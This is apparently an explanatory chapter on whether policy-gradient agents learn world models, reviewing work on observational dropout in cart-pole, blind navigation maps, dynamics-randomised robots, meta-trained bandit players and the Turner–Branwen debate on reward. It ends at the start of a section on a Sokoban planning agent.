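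Even a rough guess at the second observation would have helped. If the guess had shown only that the pole was starting to turn left, the on/off rule would have pushed left next. When observations are missing, a policy that can fill the gaps earns more reward, but more accurate guesses raise the reward only if they lead to better actions.

Freeman and colleagues created this situation in a harder version of cart-pole. A second team trained agents to cross unfamiliar houses without sight.

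### Observational dropout

The agent in the cart-pole experiment consists of two networks. One is a small memoryless policy. The other takes an observation and an action and outputs an invented next observation. Freeman and colleagues call it the world model, but "filler" is a more neutral name, since the experiments are meant to find out how far it models anything. Each step goes like this:

1. The real cart and pole move according to the physics, whatever the policy sees.
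2. With probability $p$, the policy receives the real observation.
3. Otherwise it receives the filler's output. The filler computes this from the policy's previous observation, real or invented, and the policy's last action.
4. The policy picks its next action, with no signal to show which kind of observation it has received.

With $M$ for the filler and $s_{t+1}$ for the real state, the policy's next observation is

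$$o_{t+1} = \begin{cases} s_{t+1} & \text{with probability } p, \\ M(o_t, a_t) & \text{with probability } 1-p. \end{cases}$$

At $p$ = 10%, the agent receives an average of nine invented observations between real ones, and at 5% it receives an average of nineteen. The filler's errors can build up until the next real observation resets it.

The reward always comes from the real cart and pole, and training adjusts the weights of both networks to increase it. The training code never compares an invented observation with the real one. If the filler learns to predict the pole's movement, it is because doing so increased the reward.

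The training algorithm is a population-based form of REINFORCE, which randomises the weights where the ordinary form randomises the actions. Let $w$ stand for all the weights of both networks. In its usual form, the algorithm draws many versions of $w$ from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, runs each version on the task, and estimates

$$\nabla_\mu\, \mathbb{E}[R(w)] = \mathbb{E}\left[R(w)\,\frac{w-\mu}{\sigma^2}\right].$$

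The mean moves towards the versions that scored well. For the pole, each generation had 384 versions, each scored by its average over 16 runs, and training lasted 10,000 generations. The formula uses the same logarithm trick as the ordinary policy gradient, but the method still differs considerably from PPO because it assigns credit to whole sets of weights and never to individual actions. Freeman and colleagues say that the type of optimization matters little for their purpose, which seems reasonable, but they didn't test PPO.

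### Swinging the pole up

The swing-up task starts with the pole hanging down. The agent has to add energy until the pole reaches the top, then remove energy to keep it there. No linear policy can do both. The reward is highest when the cart is at the centre and the pole is upright. Balancing alone would be a poor test of the filler, because gains derived from random dynamics can keep the pole up.

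A score above about 500 means that the agent swings the pole up and balances it most of the time. Agents reached this score at $p$ = 10%, and at 5% they solved the task about half the time. This is impressive for agents that see only one frame in ten or twenty, but the score measures how well the two networks perform together. The filler could be producing a signal that only the policy network can use and that doesn't resemble a moving pole.

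To check this, Freeman and colleagues discarded the partner and trained a new policy from scratch with the filler as its entire environment. Each state the filler produced became the filler's next input. They then connected the new policy to the real cart-pole, which it had never encountered during training. Whatever the policy had learned about how a pole swings must therefore have come from the filler.

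Some of these policies could swing up the real pole. A score above about 300 meant that the policy swung the pole up and balanced it briefly, while policies below that mark mostly spun the pole or drove the cart off the screen. The researchers repeated the experiment ten times for each value of $p$, and the best results came from fillers trained at roughly 3–5%, where the original agents were already starting to fail. At high values of $p$ no useful model formed, because the policy received enough real frames to do without one.

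In one filler trained at $p$ = 5%, the pole comes to rest at a tilt, so a policy trained in it balances the pole off the vertical. On the real cart, this policy still swings the pole up and holds it for a while before it falls. In other fillers, the pole can't stay balanced for long. Freeman and colleagues explain that balancing near the top is easy enough to need only an occasional real observation, whereas swinging the pole up depends on the filler. This fits the rest of the evidence, including the wide range of gains that balance a pole. The reward shaped the filler's dynamics mainly where a wrong prediction would have hurt performance.

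They also trained a network in the conventional way to predict the next observation, using data that a model-free agent had produced while learning the task. Policies trained inside the filler did better on the real cart-pole than those trained inside a predictor of the same size, but this advantage disappeared when the predictor was made ten times wider. The smaller predictor may have done worse because it was trained on every transition and so used capacity on ones that hardly affect the score. The size of the filler in this comparison is unclear, however. The main text gives 120 hidden units, while the appendix describes a filler with 30 and reports that larger ones made no meaningful difference.

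### Accurate in two directions

A grid world shows more clearly what a filler has learned, because the correct prediction is simple. The agent moves around a 12-by-12 board with 30 apples, which increase its reward, and 30 fires, which reduce it. It sees the 5-by-5 area around itself. When it steps right, everything in view should shift one column to the left, so the filler has to guess only the new column.

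Freeman and colleagues compared two kinds of filler. A convolutional filler applies one small rule to every square, using the action and the contents of that square and its four neighbours. For a step to the right, it needs to learn to copy the square on the right. A fully connected filler has separate weights for each square, so it has to learn the shift separately for each one. It has almost nine times as many weights (10,650 against 1,201) and could represent the correct shift more exactly.

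In a typical convolutional filler, trained at $p$ = 75%, the invented view reliably matched the real one after steps down or to the right, but not after steps in the other directions. Freeman and colleagues consider two directions sufficient for the task, presumably because an agent can favour the moves whose results it can predict. This filler would not count as a world model under a definition that limits the error for every state and action, although an agent can do well with it. The most accurate fillers tended to be those trained with $p$ near 50%.

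The fully connected fillers produced nothing recognisable as a shifted view, yet the policies trained with them scored almost as well as those trained with convolutional fillers. These policies had learned to use the filler's output as some kind of code, and the cart-pole policy could have done the same.

The method was also tested on images, in a car-racing game. A separate network, trained beforehand to compress and reconstruct images, reduced each frame to 16 numbers, so the system didn't learn from reward alone. The filler predicted how those numbers would change. Agents could still drive the track with 70% of real frames missing. When converted back into images, the filler's predictions showed the car shifting sideways on the road and bends approaching. They once showed a bend that wasn't there, which remained until a real frame corrected it, and they tended not to show the car's forward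 motion unless a bend was in view.

The researchers also froze the racing filler and trained a linear policy on its ten hidden units alone. Average scores were highest with fillers trained at a $p$ of around 40%. The hidden units were therefore useful for driving, but this is weaker evidence of prediction than the pole transfer, because a unit that responds only to the current bend would also be useful.

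### Did the design supply the model?

The filler takes an observation and an action and returns something in the format of an observation, so its inputs and outputs already have the form of a transition rule. Since the designers built this component into the agent, the experiments can't show that an ordinary policy network would develop one by itself.

A reviewer for NeurIPS 2019, the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper, went further and argued that training doesn't push the filler to predict anything if the policy is expressive enough to distinguish invented observations from real ones. The two networks then act as one recurrent policy, with the filler's output as its memory. Freeman and colleagues accept that this can happen but reply that they usually kept their policies too small for it. They offer the fully connected grid-world filler as their own counterexample.

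In the cart-pole task, the transfer test is better evidence than the policy's size that the two networks don't merely share a private code. Such a code would be useless for training a new policy, yet new policies learned to swing up a real pole. So a network with a component that can represent the dynamics can learn a rough version of them from reward alone, without any prediction target. It is unknown how far this extends beyond the trained task. Another NeurIPS reviewer pointed out that a good forward model of a racing car should also help an agent that has to drive backwards, and that the emergent models had not been tested this way.

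### Crossing a house blind

The agent in *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents* (Wijmans, Savva and colleagues, 2023) is a general-purpose recurrent network with no component for maps or predictions. It has 2,000 steps to reach a point in an unfamiliar house, for example five metres north and two metres west of the start. At each step it can move forward 0.25 m, turn 10 degrees left or right, or stop.

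The agent receives the goal's coordinates and its own position and heading relative to the start. It also receives its previous action and, within half a metre of the goal, the remaining distance. It has no camera or touch sensor. The layout of the house is therefore hidden, and the agent can discover it only by trying to move and checking whether its position changes as usual.

Training used a version of PPO that runs on many processors at once, with 3D scans of 483 real scenes and about two billion steps. The agent earned reward for shortening the walkable route to the goal and for stopping within 0.2 m of it, minus a small penalty per step. This reward depends on the walls, because the shortest route bends around them. But the agent never receives the reward as an input, and there is no reward during testing.

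The test consisted of 1,008 trips in 18 new scenes. Efficiency in the table is a standard score that counts a failed trip as zero and a successful one as the length of the shortest route divided by the distance travelled.

| Agent | Success | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Blind agent | 95.1% | 62.9% |
| "Bug" rule with perfect advice | 100% | 46.0% |
| Earlier agent with a depth camera | 94.0% | 83.0% |

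The bug rule is a classic method for robots that know only their position. The robot heads straight for the goal, follows any wall it hits until it gets past, and then heads for the goal again. Wijmans and colleagues supplied the bug rule with the correct choice of left or right at each wall, but the blind agent still took much shorter routes.

The agent's success depends on memory. When the researchers limited the trained agent to its current observation, its success rate fell to nearly 0%. Performance kept rising as they let it use more of its past, up to about 1,000 steps, in which it travels 89 m on average. The agent had never trained with these limits, so the results exaggerate how much memory the task requires. Agents trained with a short memory from the start did better than those whose memory was cut after training, but even with 256 steps, the longest limit that was practical to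 train, they didn't match the unrestricted agent.

The agent has also learned to detect collisions. A linear probe on its memory could determine with 98% accuracy on new data whether the last move had hit something, and 10 of the memory's 3,072 numbers were enough for 96%. Detecting collisions requires some standard for how far a forward step normally goes, but it doesn't require a map, because comparing the last two positions would reveal most collisions.

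In another experiment, Wijmans and colleagues trained agents in a single house, with coordinates that stayed fixed between episodes. These agents learned almost perfect shortest paths and didn't follow walls. They succeeded every time in that house but never in a new one. When the layout doesn't change, training can build the routes into the weights, just as it can tune them to a cart that always weighs 1 kg. The agent needs to store information about the layout in memory only when the house changes between episodes.

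### Giving one agent's memory to another

The best evidence that the memory contains a layout comes from an experiment in which Wijmans and colleagues copy one agent's memory into another. The first agent finds its way from a start S to a target T. They then copy its final memory into a second agent, which has the same design and sensors, and send that agent from S to T. The second agent trains separately on many such memories. Its training doesn't affect the first agent, so the first agent can't learn to store information specifically to help the second. They test the agents in houses that neither has seen in training.

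With the transplanted memory, the second agent reached 85.0% efficiency, compared with 62.9% for the first. This comparison slightly overstates the memory's benefit, because the researchers excluded trips that the first agent had failed. Excluding those trips would by itself raise the first agent's figure to about 66%.

A fairer measure compares the trained agent's memory with two controls. Some second agents started with an empty memory, and others received the memory of an untrained network with random weights, which the researchers had walked along the same route. The random network's memory was no better than an empty one. Second agents given the trained agent's memory outperformed both control groups by 13 percentage points in efficiency and 4 points in success. Passing the route through a recurrent network therefore isn't enough to produce the useful contents, which come from training.

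The transplanted memory was equally useful for the journey back from T to S, whereas a memory that stored only the sequence of moves would mostly help on an exact repeat of the trip. The second agent also skipped most of the first agent's detours. In a sample of 216 trips, 62% included at least one loop that led nowhere, with an average length of about 8 m. The second agent sometimes crossed ground that the first agent had never covered. On trips where the first agent had been inefficient, the second agent's path to T was on average 0.32 m from the nearest point on the first agent's path, and 0.55 m on the way back. These distances are small for a house, and roughly what one would expect from cutting corners.

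The transplant shows that a network can use this memory to choose better actions. But the second agent learned to use such memories through its own training, so the experiment doesn't establish that the first agent uses its memory in the same way. Shortening the first agent's memory does show that the agent depends on it.

### Decoding a floor plan

Wijmans and colleagues also trained a separate network to decode a map directly from the agent's final memory. The map showed free and blocked space within 2.5 m of where the agent had been. They scored each decoded map by dividing the area where it overlapped the true map by the total area the two covered. Maps decoded from the trained agent's memory scored 32.5% on average, against 12.5% for maps decoded from the memory of an untrained network that had followed the same kind of route.

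A score of 32.5% is modest. Two shapes of equal size score 32.5% when they share about half their area, and 12.5% when they share less than a quarter. The decoder is also far more complicated than a linear probe, and it learned the general layout of houses from many examples. When the agent had walked along one wall, the decoder often drew a second wall parallel to it, as in a corridor. Some of that floor plan came from the decoder rather than the agent's memory, and Wijmans and colleagues acknowledge that the memory isn't sufficient by itself.

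This is less of a problem because the same kind of decoder, trained the same way, did much worse on the memory of an untrained network. The decoded plans support the idea that the agent's memory contains a rough map, and the transplant strengthens that evidence.

The memory is also selective. Other decoders predicted the agent's earlier positions from its memory. For positions 100 steps back, their average error was 1.0 m, against 3.2 m when they received the memory from a different trip. The errors were larger for positions on a detour. A dead end that the agent has already left has little bearing on how to reach the goal, and the memory keeps less of it. Wijmans and colleagues therefore describe the maps as task-dependent.

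Decoding was much less successful for an agent with a depth camera. The random memory scored slightly higher than the trained one on overlap (42.9% against 40.1%), but the trained memory scored higher on accuracy averaged over free and blocked space (61.8% against 53.1%). Wijmans and colleagues found no convincing evidence either way. They suggest that maps emerge only when the task has no easier solution, and an agent that can see the wall in front of it has less need to store where the wall is. The agent could still keep a sparser record, such as which rooms connect, that this decoder would miss.

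### A map of places and a rule of motion

Wijmans and colleagues use "map" to mean a spatial representation that supports behaviour such as taking shortcuts. They don't claim to have found a cognitive map in the stricter neuroscientific sense, which would require the agent to reach a goal from any starting place without being told where it started. The stricter term usually also implies specialised cells in the hippocampus. Li and colleagues count these maps as representations of the state of the world, which don't include the effects of actions.

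In this task it is easy to write down what a map leaves out. Let $x_t$ be the agent's position and $h_t$ its heading. A forward move then gives

$$x_{t+1} = \begin{cases} x_t + 0.25\,(\cos h_t, \sin h_t) & \text{if the way is clear,} \\ \text{a shorter move, or none} & \text{if something blocks it.} \end{cases}$$

The first line is a law of motion that is the same in every house. The map only determines which line applies at a given place. An accurate predictor needs both the law and the map, and a floor plan doesn't contain the 0.25 m or the effect of a turn. The decoding results and the transplant are evidence that the first agent records its surroundings, but they don't show that any part of it computes where a possible move would take it.

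Another experiment bears more directly on the rule of motion. Wijmans and colleagues switched off a second agent's position and heading readings, so it had to navigate using the transplanted memory and knowledge of its last action. It often completed trips of up to 5 m. To do this reliably, it had to work out how far its moves had taken it, including those that ended at a wall.

That agent had trained without the readings, though, and it needed an extra reward for turning in the right direction. It could have learned the rule of motion during that training, so its success isn't evidence that the first agent had learned the rule. The first agent had little need for the rule, since its sensor showed the result of every move.

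## Robots and bandit players that must infer hidden parameters

The blind agents that crossed unfamiliar houses stored a rough layout because the layout changed between episodes. An agent could likewise store an estimate of a physical parameter that changes between episodes. A single memoryless policy can balance a pole over a wide range of cart masses without estimating the mass, but other tasks require different actions at different masses, and a policy with memory can tell those masses apart.

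Roboticists create such tasks on purpose. A simulator never matches a real robot exactly, so they train the policy in many versions of the simulator and hope that it will treat the real robot as one more version. They call this dynamics randomisation. At the start of each episode, the simulator draws a set of physical parameters $\mu$, such as masses and friction coefficients, from a distribution $\rho$. Training then maximises the average reward over all the draws:

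$$\mathbb{E}_{\mu \sim \rho}\left[\,\mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta,\, \mu}\,[R(\tau)]\,\right].$$

The policy doesn't receive $\mu$. It can earn reward by choosing actions that work tolerably for every value of $\mu$, or by inferring something about the current value and adjusting its actions.

### Weighing the cart with one push

Suppose the cart and pole are at rest with the pole upright, and the agent pushes right with 10 N. From this state, CartPole's equations of motion reduce to

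$$F = \left(m_c + \frac{m_p}{4}\right)\ddot x.$$

The next observation shows the cart moving at 0.0988 m/s. It gained this speed in 0.02 s, so it accelerated at 4.94 m/s². Dividing 10 N by 4.94 m/s² gives about 2.02 kg, and subtracting a quarter of the 0.1 kg pole leaves 2.0 kg for the cart.

The calculation also uses the earlier velocity and the push, which a memoryless policy no longer has. A recurrent policy can keep both in its internal state.

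Real sensors are noisy. An error of up to 0.01 m/s in the measured change could put the estimate anywhere between 1.8 and 2.2 kg. Combining evidence from many pushes makes the estimate more accurate, but that also takes memory.

Some parameters are hard to separate even with good sensors. Starting from rest with the pole upright, a 1.9 kg cart with a 0.5 kg pole accelerates exactly like a 2.0 kg cart with a 0.1 kg pole, because $m_c + m_p/4$ is the same for both. If the pole leans by 0.05 rad, the accelerations of the two carts differ by only about 1.5%. *Not Only Domain Randomization* (Ding, 2021) describes the same difficulty in robots, where more friction in a joint can cancel the effect of a lighter limb. Recovering each parameter exactly is then an ill-posed problem.

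A controller often doesn't need to distinguish between two sets of parameters that produce nearly the same motion, because the same actions suit both. A policy trained on reward may therefore store some combination of mass and friction that affects its choices. A probe for mass alone could then do badly even though the policy's memory contains useful information about the dynamics.

### A puck of unknown weight

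In *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated robot arm to push a puck to a target on a table. They randomised 95 parameters, including the mass of each part of the arm, the puck's mass (0.1 to 0.4 kg) and its friction (0.1 to 5). The reward was 0 when the puck was at the target and −1 otherwise.

Their algorithm is a recurrent form of deterministic policy gradient. It has a critic that estimates future reward for each possible action, and it shifts the policy's action in the direction that raises the estimate. The critic received the true parameters during training, which the policy never did. The recurrent policy was an LSTM, a common type of network with an internal memory. These were the success rates:

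| Policy | Simulation | Real arm | Trials on real arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent | 91% | 89% | 28 |
| No internal memory, but sees the last eight states and actions | 87% | 70% | 20 |
| Memoryless | 83% | 67% | 12 |
| Memoryless, trained without randomisation | 51% | 0% | 10 |

In engineering, "system identification" means estimating a system's parameters from its behaviour. In the explicit form, a separate module estimates the mass and friction, and the policy takes those estimates as inputs. Peng and colleagues argue that a recurrent policy can identify the system implicitly. Its memory summarises past states and actions, and training determines what the summary contains, so nobody has to decide in advance which parameters matter.

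The results are consistent with this account but don't establish it. The memoryless policy succeeded in 83% of simulated episodes, so most of the task, like most of CartPole, requires no estimate. On the real arm, there were so few trials that the recurrent policy's lead over each randomised alternative is less than two standard errors.

Memory may also have helped by averaging noisy readings of the puck's position, which would improve the score without representing friction at all. The randomised conditions included sensor noise and irregular delays between actions, and leaving these out of training reduced success more than leaving out variation in mass or friction. On the real arm, recurrent policies trained without sensor noise succeeded in only 25% of trials and those trained with regular timing in 29%, against 64% for policies trained with fixed arm masses and 48% for those trained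 with fixed puck friction. Peng and colleagues didn't examine what the memory held. When they attached a packet of crisps to the underside of the puck, which changed how it slid, the recurrent policy still succeeded 91% of the time. That could come from a quick estimate of the new friction or from a way of pushing that works at most levels of friction.

### Reading a robot hand's memory

*Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (2018) compares policies with and without memory on a five-fingered robot hand that turns a block to one requested orientation after another. OpenAI trained the policies with PPO in a simulation with randomised physics. On the real hand, the recurrent policy completed a median of 13 rotations in a row, while two versions with a memoryless policy completed 3.5 and 3. The memoryless policies often got stuck and ran out of time.

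In simulation without any randomisation, recurrent and memoryless policies reached the same performance in the same time. Memory therefore became useful only when conditions varied, although switching off the randomisation also removed the sensor noise. The researchers then tried to predict the block's size from the LSTM's state after five seconds of handling. They correctly identified the block as larger or smaller than average in 80% of cases.

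Their next project, *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019), included a more thorough version of this test. The probe was a small network with one hidden layer of 64 units. It took the policy's memory as input and predicted whether a parameter was above or below its average. The researchers trained separate probes for several moments in an episode and tested them in new simulated environments.

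At the first step, the probes did little better than guessing. After a few seconds of handling, accuracy for the cube's size exceeded 80%, but accuracy for its mass stayed between 50% and 60%. The plain block's mass varied almost eightfold, from 23 to 179 g, while its size varied only from 4.6 to 6.4 cm. The range of variation therefore doesn't explain why the memory reflects size so much better.

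The researchers think the difference reflects how much each parameter matters to the task. They point out that a policy for turning a plain block stored more information about mass than the Rubik's Cube policy did. The block policy tosses the block to flip it, so it needs to control how much force it applies, while the Rubik's Cube policy turns the cube slowly to keep the faces aligned. This is plausible, but size may also be easier to detect. A larger cube holds the fingers further apart, and such tests need controls because a probe might infer size from the current observation alone.

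They also measured how precisely the probe could determine the size from the memory. With the range divided into eight equal bins, a guess leaves 3 bits of uncertainty. The probe's uncertainty fell to about 2 bits within five seconds and stayed there, which is equivalent to narrowing the size down to four of the eight bins, or a range of roughly 9 mm. They conclude that their policies store only the information they need to act optimally. The evidence doesn't establish this, because a stronger probe might recover more, and nobody knows how precise an estimate of the size an optimal policy needs.

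Policies trained on more varied conditions held more information in memory. Across four block policies trained on increasingly wide ranges of conditions, the accuracy of predicting block size from memory rose from 68% to 75%, 79% and 83%. But the policies with wider ranges had also trained for longer (0.6, 4.4 and 13.8 days for the first three), so the increase could be due to variety, longer training or both.

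To test whether the policy depends on its memory, the researchers interfered with the memory during 10,000 simulated trials of 50 flips each. Normally, the first flip took about 1.6 seconds longer than later ones, which settled at around four seconds. When they erased the memory after the tenth and thirtieth flips, the next flip took longer, and then the policy sped up again. When they kept the memory but replaced the physical parameters, making the memory outdated, the policy also slowed down, and it failed more often than after an erasure. A memory that only smoothed out sensor noise wouldn't produce that result, so this is the strongest evidence in the paper that the memory stores information about the dynamics.

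In another test, they disabled a random joint partway through. Failures jumped, then declined as the policy adjusted, but its performance never quite matched that of a policy controlling a robot with a joint broken from the start.

These interventions change everything in the memory, or everything in the physics, at once. Nobody in these experiments altered only the part of the memory that encodes size to see whether the fingers then moved as if the cube were larger. Together, the probes and interventions support the limited claim that the reward-trained policy gathers information about its current dynamics within a few seconds and acts on it. This information isn't a transition rule, because knowing that the cube is large isn't enough to predict where it will be after a finger moves.

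### Parameters supplied during training

The robot hand had to learn by itself that collecting information about the cube was useful. *RMA* (Kumar, Fu and colleagues, 2021) made this kind of learning easier for a 12 kg four-legged robot by splitting the problem in two.

An encoder network first compressed 17 numbers describing the robot's conditions into eight. The 17 numbers gave the mass and position of the robot's load, the strength of its 12 motors, the friction of the ground and the local height of the terrain. The walking policy received the eight numbers along with the current state of the robot's joints and its previous action. PPO trained the encoder and the policy together on reward alone, so gradients from the reward determined which information the eight numbers kept.

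A real robot doesn't have access to the 17 numbers, so in a second stage another network learned to estimate the eight compressed numbers from the last half-second of states and actions. This network learned through supervised learning, by minimising the squared error between its estimates and the true values. Reward shaped the information that the policy used, but the network that infers this information was trained to predict it, so the system is weaker evidence about policy gradients than the robot hand.

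In simulated tests with conditions somewhat beyond the training range, a policy given the true eight numbers succeeded 76.2% of the time, and one given estimates of them succeeded 73.5% of the time. A policy trained with randomisation but no information about the parameters succeeded 62.4% of the time, more often than a system that estimated the original 17 numbers (56.5%). Kumar and colleagues conclude that explicit estimates are difficult to make and unnecessary. Since different parameters can have the same effect on the robot's movements, the eight numbers leave out distinctions that the walking policy doesn't need.

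They also considered training a single policy directly on the history of states and actions. They report that this produced unnatural gaits and poor performance in simulation, but they give no figures. Policies trained on reward alone may learn to infer the hidden parameters slowly or unreliably, even where doing so clearly helps.

When the real robot walked onto oily plastic, two of its eight estimated numbers changed. They stayed changed after the robot had recovered its rhythm, with its motors now pushing slightly harder. The numbers seem to reflect how slippery the ground is. Kumar and colleagues describe the eight numbers as encoding how behaviour should change, and don't claim that they are physically accurate. Even combined with the current state and the action, they may not be enough to predict the next state.

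Robotics researchers still train recurrent policies in simulations with randomised physics. *DexHOT* (2026), for example, trains a robot hand with a 1,024-unit LSTM in 524,288 simulated environments and randomises the object's mass, size and friction. But several recent projects build an estimate of the hidden parameters into the system, so they offer less evidence about whether training on reward alone would produce one.

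*PrivilegedDreamer* (Byrd, Crandell and colleagues, 2025) justifies building in an explicit estimate of hidden parameters by citing earlier work that found a recurrent memory captures them poorly unless training targets them. Its system is model-based: it learns to predict future states, and a separate recurrent module estimates the hidden mass or friction. In one task, a robot arm has to move heavy objects to the left and light ones to the right, so the goal depends on the mass. The system scored 555, compared with 168 for the standard model-based method it extends and 75 for the model-free soft actor-critic. In another task, where a paddle throws a ball of unknown mass into a goal, soft actor-critic did best, with 946 against 789, although it has no module for estimating mass. An estimate seems to help far more when the right action changes sharply with the parameter.

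Byrd and colleagues also found that training the memory to predict the hidden parameter wasn't enough. On the sorting task, a version that made this extra prediction but didn't pass the estimate directly to the policy scored only 88. The policy may fail to make good use of the mass even when the memory has been trained to contain it.

*Beyond Domain Randomization* (2026) is more critical of implicit encoders. It argues that they learn correlations between a robot's history and its hidden parameters without a causal or predictive understanding of the dynamics, and that robots using them react rather than anticipate under severe disturbances. This suspicion is reasonable, since none of the probes described above tested prediction, but it also supports the paper's case for a rival method, which adapts walking robots with an explicit dynamics model.

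*SleepWalking* (2026) examines what can be recovered about physical conditions and terrain from the memory of a walking robot without vision. The robot is also trained to reconstruct such hidden information, so a successful recovery shows that its memory contains the information, but not that the robot learned to store it because of the task reward.

### What a bandit player has to remember

The contents of a perfect memory are hard to specify for a robot, but they can be worked out exactly for a bandit. A bandit is a game in which the player repeatedly chooses between levers, or "arms", each with its own fixed but unknown probability of paying out. In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) trained LSTM networks on two-armed games of 20 pulls, with new payout probabilities for every game. They used Impala, a policy-gradient algorithm,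 and rewarded the networks only for winning.

If each arm's payout probability is drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, a player who ignores the outcomes wins an average of 10 times in 20 pulls. A player who knew the better arm in advance would average 13.3. Unlike in CartPole, no single rule that ignores the hidden parameters comes close to the best score, so the reward strongly favours a player that learns during the game.

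After $s$ wins and $f$ losses on an arm, the probability that its next pull wins is

$$\frac{s+1}{s+f+2}.$$

Suppose the left arm has won three times and lost once, and the right arm has won its only pull. The formula gives 4/6 for the left and 2/3 for the right. These are equal, but the player may still have reason to prefer one arm.

With two pulls left, however, the right arm is the better choice. If it wins, its estimate rises to 3/4 and the player pulls it again. If it loses, its estimate falls to 1/2 and the player goes back to the left arm at 2/3. The last pull is therefore worth

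$$\tfrac{2}{3}\cdot\tfrac{3}{4} + \tfrac{1}{3}\cdot\tfrac{2}{3} \approx 0.722.$$

If the player pulls left first, a win raises the left arm's estimate to only 5/7, and after a loss the player switches to the right arm at 2/3. The last pull is then worth about 0.698. The first pull is worth the same on either arm, so the difference comes from how much the player learns from it, which is more for an arm that has been pulled once than for one that has been pulled four times.

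A memory that held only the two estimates, 2/3 and 2/3, would not capture this. The player needs the number of wins and losses for each arm, but not their order. These four counts also determine how many of the 20 pulls remain.

A Bayes-optimal player starts with the correct probabilities for each kind of game, updates them after every pull and chooses the action with the highest expected total reward. For these bandits, a known method computes its choices from the counts. The trained networks earned almost exactly as much as this player. In the examples that Mikulik and colleagues show, the networks also kept playing well for 30 pulls, although they had trained on games of 20.

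Two players can earn the same score through different computations, so the researchers also compared the players' memories. They fed both players the same sequence of pulls and outcomes. They then trained a network to translate the LSTM's memory into the optimal player's counts, and checked whether the optimal player, starting from the translated counts, would act as the LSTM did. This worked well. Translating the counts into the LSTM's memory worked less well, probably because that memory also recorded the order of events, which the counts leave out.

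Counts were often just as easy to read from the memory of an untrained network, which limits what the translation shows. A large recurrent network with random weights tends to end up in a different state after every different history, so its state already contains the counts. The better evidence is therefore the combination of readable counts and actions that match the optimal player's. Training seems to have changed mainly how the network uses its memory to choose actions.

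The counts in the agent's memory can be considered a world model, because they determine the probability that each arm will give a reward, and there is nothing else to predict in a bandit task. The memory therefore contains the rule that connects actions to their results, as accurately as the evidence allows. This is a stronger finding than the discovery of a cube's size in a robot hand's memory, but only because the bandit's world is so small. Mikulik and colleagues say that the result depends on training reaching the optimal policy, which may not happen in harder tasks. It also depends on the training objective. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) reports that altered training produces agents that respond to risk, or to their own lack of knowledge, in ways that a Bayes-optimal player wouldn't.

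### Turner and Branwen on what reward produces

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, and Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, disagree about how much this kind of result should change our understanding of policy-gradient training. They argue mainly about whether a trained agent pursues reward. This bears on world models because an agent that chooses actions for the reward they will bring has to predict what those actions will do.

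Turner claims that in model-free policy-gradient methods such as REINFORCE and PPO, reward reinforces whatever computations led to it, and the trained network need not represent reward or try to obtain it. The policy-gradient formula supports this, since the advantage $A_t$ scales updates to the weights and is not used after training. A CartPole policy that pushes right whenever $4\psi + \dot\psi$ is positive earns the maximum reward, but it contains nothing that could represent reward or a plan for getting more. Turner excludes algorithms such as tree search, which do optimise reward because they compare the outcomes of possible moves.

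He also objects to reasoning from what an optimal agent would do. Many sets of weights can produce the same optimal behaviour, some using a world model and others using heuristics. The set that training finds depends on the tendencies of the training process, and training usually stops well before the optimum.

Branwen replies that a model-free method can train a network that itself runs a model-based algorithm. His example is a bandit in which the better arm sometimes changes. Suppose REINFORCE, a model-free method, trains a network that receives no input, and left is the better arm. The network learns to choose left, and after a change it keeps choosing left until further training slowly shifts it to the other arm. Now suppose the network is recurrent and receives its past rewards. After a change it loses a few times and then switches, even though its weights are frozen. Branwen's explanation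 is that the network's memory tracks the probability that the arms have changed, and that it picks whichever arm now has the higher expected reward.

The work of Mikulik and colleagues supports Branwen on the main point, since a policy-gradient method produced networks that infer hidden probabilities and use them almost perfectly. But the result doesn't show that the networks look ahead. A network could learn which arm to pull for each set of counts without simulating the next pull. Evidence of planning has to come from other agents, such as one trained on the puzzle game Sokoban.

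The two positions are also closer than they sound. Turner doesn't deny that a network may contain a world model. Branwen thinks that reward can remove one. If Othello had a button that won the game on the first move, he argues, an optimal player would learn to press it and nothing else about the game. He also accepts that a rule that takes little compute could replace the recurrent network in his own example.

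Reward may do little to distinguish a player that infers which arm is better from one that follows a simple switching rule. Suppose the better arm pays out 90% of the time and the other 10%, with a 5% chance that they swap before each pull. After a long winning run on the left arm, one loss leaves a 64% chance that left is the better arm for the next pull, so a Bayesian player stays. A second loss in a row reduces the chance to 20%, and the player switches. A network that simply switched after two consecutive losses would make the same choices.

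The two players choose differently after a loss, a win and another loss. The Bayesian player now puts the chance at 49% and switches, while the simple rule stays with the left arm. Switching gains an average of 0.014 wins on that pull. An experimenter can tell the players apart by this choice, but the gain is so small that it gives policy-gradient training only a very weak signal in favor of the player with the model.

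## Planning in a Sokoban agent trained without a model

A policy-gradient method can produce a network that infers hidden probabilities, but the bandit players could have done this without looking ahead. Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes, allows a more direct test of planning. If an agent plans, its network should represent a route for each box before it moves any of them. Researchers have found such routes in agents trained without a model and have identified the weights that compute them.

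### A puzzle with permanent mistakes

The player moves up, down, left or right around a small walled grid and has to get four boxes onto four targets. Walking into a box pushes it one square further if that square is free. The player can't pull a box. With $p$ for the player's square and $d$ for one step in the chosen direction, the dynamics are

$$p \to \begin{cases} p+d & \text{if } p+d \text{ is free,} \\ p+d,\ \text{and the box on } p+d \text{ moves to } p+2d & \text{if } p+2d \text{ is free,} \\ p & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

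Sokoban has few rules, but it is hard because some mistakes are permanent. A box pushed into a corner stays there, since the player would have to stand inside a wall to push it out.

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, gave their agents a reward of 1 for pushing a box onto a target and 10 for solving the level. The penalty was 1 for pushing a box off a target and 0.01 for each step. Taking the nearest reward can make a level unsolvable. Suppose one target lies at the entrance to a corridor, and another target and its box lie at the far end. Pushing a box onto the first target earns 1 but blocks the only way in, so the agent can no longer earn the 10 for solving the level.

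The agents were tested on new levels, so they couldn't rely on memorised solutions. Even so, a high score is weak evidence of planning, because a simpler agent solved about 95% of the ordinary levels. This agent had a single recurrent layer that ran once per move, and Guez and colleagues erased its memory at every step. They collected harder levels by filtering out those it could solve.

### The DRC agent

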